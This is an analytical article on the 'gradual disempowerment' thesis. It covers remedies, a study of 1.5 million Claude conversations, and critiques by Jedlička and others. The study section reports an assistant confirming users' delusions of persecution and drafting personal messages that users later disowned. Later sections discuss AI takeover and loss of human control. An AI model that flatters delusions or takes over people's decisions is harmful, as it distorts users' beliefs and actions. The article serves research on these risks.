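After 50 years, the slower-growing holding has more than quadrupled, but it makes up only about 19% of the total. Its owners are better off in absolute terms if the things they buy do not become much more expensive. But if the price of land rises in line with total wealth, they can buy only about 38% as much land as before.

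The illustration assumes that the two growth rates differ and stay constant for decades, that the holdings remain separate, that nobody redistributes wealth between them, and that the law protects both. Most importantly, it assumes that the owners of the slower holding have no stake in the faster one, which is the point disputed in the ownership objection. If they owned both, their share of wealth would not fall.

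People's wealth can grow more slowly than that of AI-run businesses even if both earn the same return. If both earn 6% and people spend half of their return on living, their wealth grows at 3%. The same can happen among people, since those with little capital have to spend a larger share of what it earns. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, discusses this divergence on Forethought's podcast, including how full automation could cause runaway inequality as capital becomes a substitute for labor. People as a group could then keep a large share of the wealth while most individuals lost theirs.

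### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They begin with measurement, because people cannot respond to a loss of influence that they do not notice. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's shares, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still produce. The complexity of new laws could be a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them.

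Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenues to support people and subsidize their participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more wealth is lost to a rule, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. The tax would also make people depend on the state in the way the paper warns about.

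Other proposals would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests, and better forecasting. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems aligned. This mostly describes a solution that is still missing, as they more or less admit when they write that no compelling positive vision exists yet.

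Duvenaud has since worked mainly on forecasting and on drawing other researchers into the subject. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others, he is training language models only on text written before a chosen date, such as 1930. They can then measure how likely a model rates real headlines from 1940 and adjust their method to improve its predictions. The same method, applied to a current model, might help people foresee the results of a policy before they choose it. Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult, and the world may now be changing too fast for methods that worked on the past.

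He also helped organise "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", a workshop on whether any good ones exist. Duvenaud reported that it reached no decisive answers, but he thought it showed the beginnings of a field. In summer 2025 he was one of four mentors to the researcher GideonF, who looked for ways that people might lose influence even if they could still shut down or modify AI systems.

The most direct remedy would be to delay building AGI. Duvenaud and his co-authors agreed that this would be good if everyone could coordinate, and Krueger has worn a T-shirt that read "Just don't build AGI" to a machine learning conference. Duvenaud doubts that the companies will agree to wait. He also fears that a halt would in practice move their work into a government program, which would be harder to correct if the wrong people gained control of it. He still considers such a halt slightly better than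 the present course.

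## Evidence and criticism of the gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues based the gradual disempowerment argument on history and economic theory. A year later, two of them, Douglas and Duvenaud, supervised *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study that looked for signs that people's conversations with Claude were distorting what they believed, valued or did. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, who led the work, was also first author of the 2023 paper on sycophancy.

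### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs ahead of a forest they care about, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

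Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They compared this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether that control does harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate or severe ratings, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

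| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

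The most common severe problem therefore appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

In severe cases of distorted belief, the assistant often agreed with users who thought they were being followed or persecuted, using words like "CONFIRMED", and the users treated each reply as further proof. The assistant reinforced these beliefs more often by agreeing with users than by inventing facts. In cases of distorted action, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. Some users sent the messages and later told the assistant "it wasn't me".

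The percentages are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it for all but the severe cases. They also found that in many conversations flagged because the user treated the assistant as an authority, the user was instead playing the master. They think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people often regret things without telling the chatbot. That is reasonable, but classification errors could make the figures too high or too low.

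### The trend and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects does not fully explain the increase.

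The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but happened gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Better models may also have left fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because they did not know it was false, but well below average when users showed signs of having made a judgment or taken an action that was not really their own. People therefore seem to dislike the result when they notice it, which they often do not.

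This could reinforce disempowering replies if developers train a model on users' approval, as with sycophancy. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had an ordinary preference model choose the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set of samples, so at least on these prompts, the preference model did little to encourage the problem and did not correct it.

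### From individuals to societies

The study shows that an assistant can reinforce a delusion or take over someone's personal decisions, and that this happens in a small share of conversations. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these people would have done better without the assistant. Some might have found the same encouragement from a friend or an internet forum. The study also covers one company's product and examines each conversation in isolation, so it misses effects that build up over months.

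The study by Sharma and colleagues measures situational disempowerment, so it does not test the claim about whole societies. By its definition, a person who sees the world accurately and acts on their own values is empowered even if nothing they do makes any difference. Someone who has lost their job to a machine, and whose vote no longer affects the government, could count as fully empowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to understand the world or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues say that the scenario in the 2025 paper could occur with or without much situational disempowerment.

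They do suggest a connection. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI working together before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more efficient but their work systematically expresses values that their human members do not hold, important work will drift away from human values. The study provides little evidence for this step, because the worrying conversations were mostly about relationships, health and society, and were rare in technical work, where such teams are already common.

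The findings are more relevant to the 2025 paper's argument that, in culture, AI systems could spread because people like them in the short term, whether or not people benefit from them. The ratings are evidence of that pressure, but the test of the preference model suggests that it need not carry over fully into training.

### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines the 2025 paper together with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He credits both with considering the economy, culture and politics alongside the technology. His main criticism is that they remain technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as developing by its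 own logic while society adapts to it. In his view, the only feedback between institutions that they include is the kind that makes matters worse.

Jedlička describes several steps missing from the argument. People respond to their interpretation of events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Warnings about AI could instead provoke people to prevent what the warnings predict. People also organise against threats to their work. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. He points out that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

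Countries would also diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union has strong employment protection and stricter AI laws, China's government controls both deployment and public discussion, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", in the words of the 2025 paper. People who form attachments to AI may campaign for it, while others may resist anything they feel takes away their freedom. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with movements of people it has displaced.

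His term *social singularity* refers to the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development. It could arrive before any technological breakthrough, because people would be reacting to what they expect.

Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this in the 2025 paper. They consider whether one institution could correct another and argue that the same connections would also carry harmful influence, so the criticism about feedback is overstated. They also give a reason to expect countries to converge: a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind its neighbors. As Jedlička notes, they say little about open conflict and assume that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution.

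That assumption applies to a late stage, when governments no longer need human soldiers. Jedlička expects resistance much earlier, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. This is the strongest part of his critique, because the paper does not explain in any detail why early resistance would fail. Duvenaud's idea of a race between declining human influence and improving coordination allows for early resistance but does not predict the outcome.

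The historical examples give Jedlička's critique less support than it needs. He acknowledges that the machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect, so it is evidence that people resist new technology but not that they succeed. He also warns that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that although past societies escaped technological traps, future ones may not. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but much less reason to think that people would keep their influence.

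### Whether democracy or competition would correct the drift

80,000 Hours (2026) released Duvenaud's interview with Rob Wiblin in January under the title *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*. His position in the interview is less definite than the title. When Wiblin said that Britain would not cancel elections just because AI had replaced its workers, Duvenaud agreed that any change would be gradual. He was also less worried about one party seizing power than about the pressures on whichever party won.

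He expects voters to object to losing their jobs, and every politician to promise to protect them. But he thinks governments will have no practical way to slow automation, so voters will keep electing people who cannot keep that promise. He pointed out that no country held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

Duvenaud's other examples come from Canada. He believes that public health officials there wanted longer COVID lockdowns, and that the government ended them sooner because it needed people at work. During a summer of forest fires, New Brunswick banned private activity such as walking in the woods but allowed industrial activity. In his view, governments are often tempted to restrict people's movements, and the needs of the economy hold them back.

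These examples are suggestive, but they have other explanations. Lockdowns were also unpopular, and governments that face elections have reason to end unpopular policies whether or not they need the labor. Emergency rules against forest fires are weak evidence about permanent restrictions. The convoy of truckers who blocked the Canadian capital to protest a vaccine requirement is a better example, because their power came directly from their work. Duvenaud argues that people in an automated economy would lose this power because they would not have trucks to block roads with.

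Duvenaud therefore expects conflict, but he thinks it could speed up the loss of freedom by giving governments a reason to restrict protest. He also expects an alliance much like Jedlička's loyalists. Technology executives would side with AI because they profit from it. Some people with little to lose would also side with it, and might campaign for the rights of their AI companions. That would leave people in the middle to defend the existing order.

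The argument that states would have to neglect their citizens depends on how fierce competition between them becomes. At the workshop Duvenaud helped organise, a political science student presented work on how rivalry limits what states can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant responded with a game-theory model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and still spend heavily on welfare. Duvenaud was pleased that someone had finally stated a position clearly enough for someone else to rebut it. The two results could both hold, since they may describe different numbers of rivals, but they show that competition alone does not determine whether states neglect their citizens.

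Wiblin also pointed out that countries today do not spend 90% of their GDP on weapons. Duvenaud accepted that history has mostly fallen between total competition and total coordination, with empires growing and then breaking up. He thinks competition will probably win in the end, but called his intuitions on this very weak.

Wiblin also objected that AI systems could use the rest of the solar system, so they would give up almost nothing by leaving people part of the Earth. Duvenaud asked who would make such an agreement, since without a single world authority nobody could make every neighbor keep it. He concluded that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening because a bad world authority could be permanent.

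Tom Davidson, who wrote a response to the 2025 paper, argued that people would keep shaping culture as long as they were the ones paying for it. Duvenaud mostly accepts this, but added that the danger to culture may come earlier, while people's votes still matter, because that would favor the spread of machines that are good at changing voters' minds.

### Whether loyal AI advisers would prevent it

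Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that if everyone had a capable and loyal AI, it could warn them that they were losing influence and suggest how to vote or what to avoid. But he doubts that governments would let the public have fully loyal AI, and he thinks people can see a bad outcome coming and still fail to prevent it. His examples are the approach of World War I, when efforts to stay safe contributed to the danger, and companies becoming more bureaucratic as they age, although everyone involved knows it happens.

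The example of companies is more convincing than that of the First World War. Nobody in 1914 had an adviser whose forecasts every government trusted, so the war is weak evidence of what such advice could achieve. Bureaucracy grows even though people understand it well, which suggests that knowledge alone is often not enough.

Duvenaud thinks the outcome would probably be good if everyone received a very capable AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity. But he expects AI to improve gradually, reach powerful people first and serve their separate interests. His forecasting project depends on a weaker version of this hope. If everyone used and trusted the same neutral models, a politician who wanted a costly international agreement could point to the models' forecast of what would happen without it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when people get good advice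 and who gets it first.

### Whether the claim is too vague

Duvenaud accepts that the central claims are vague. To say that a group has lost influence, researchers have to define what it wants and estimate what would have happened if it had wanted something else. His co-author Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to make the claims measurable. Duvenaud described this as some of the most basic work still to be done.

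*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It suggests that forecasting methods or long-term studies might then detect the loss of control before the worst effects occur.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive and remove it to save time, without anyone intending to disempower people. This is easier to check than the general claim. For example, researchers could measure how often organisations drop human review after adopting AI, and whether they restore it when decisions get worse. However, such measurements would not show that this is the main route to disempowerment.

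The argument's vagueness makes it hard to refute but does not make it false. Rising wages would be consistent with it, and if people protest successfully, Duvenaud can say that they still had some influence. The most useful test would be a place that has come to depend much less on its people's work. If its citizens kept their income and political rights for decades, as Norway's have despite its oil wealth, that would count against the claim that dependence on people's work is what protects them.

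### Whether losing control would be bad

Some readers of the 2025 paper agreed that people would probably lose control but did not mind. One argument is that locking in the values of a thousand years ago would have been a terrible mistake, so locking in today's values would be one too. Duvenaud calls this a moral optical illusion. People judge past societies by how much those societies differed from the present, so history looks like steady progress toward current values. By the same standard, a future with different values would look worse.

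Wiblin replied that this assumes there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If there are, he said, morality could be more like science, and locking in present beliefs would preserve their errors. Duvenaud answered that this would not change what people should do. Competition selects for growth, he argued, so there is no reason to expect the winning systems to care about moral facts either. If people happen to have found some, they would need to protect them.

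Wiblin then suggested that someone might prefer AI control because people could mistreat AI systems that have feelings and preferences. Duvenaud agreed that this is a serious danger, but he expects AI systems under competitive pressure to exploit other AI systems too. He would accept handing most decisions to AI if people, when asked, would still approve of how it ran things.

Duvenaud's estimate of a 70% to 80% chance of doom depends heavily on these judgments. He said the estimate would be only 5% or 10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition was valuable in itself. Two people could therefore agree about nearly everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

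### Whether sudden takeover deserves priority

Gradual disempowerment, which would take decades, may seem less urgent if misaligned AI could seize power within a few years. Duvenaud does not dispute the danger of such a takeover. He considers gradual disempowerment the more neglected problem, but he told Wiblin that it was much harder to make progress on. He also conceded that part of the remedy is not neglected, since nobody opposes better institutions. He thinks people who take seriously the possibility that human labor will lose its value still need to work out how to design institutions with the help of language models.

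Gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover also overlap, since replacing soldiers with machines would make a coup easier. Keeping people in the army would help against both. For work that helps with only one, the case for putting sudden takeover first is fairly strong, because researchers can already test models for dangerous behavior but do not yet have an agreed measure of a society's loss of influence.
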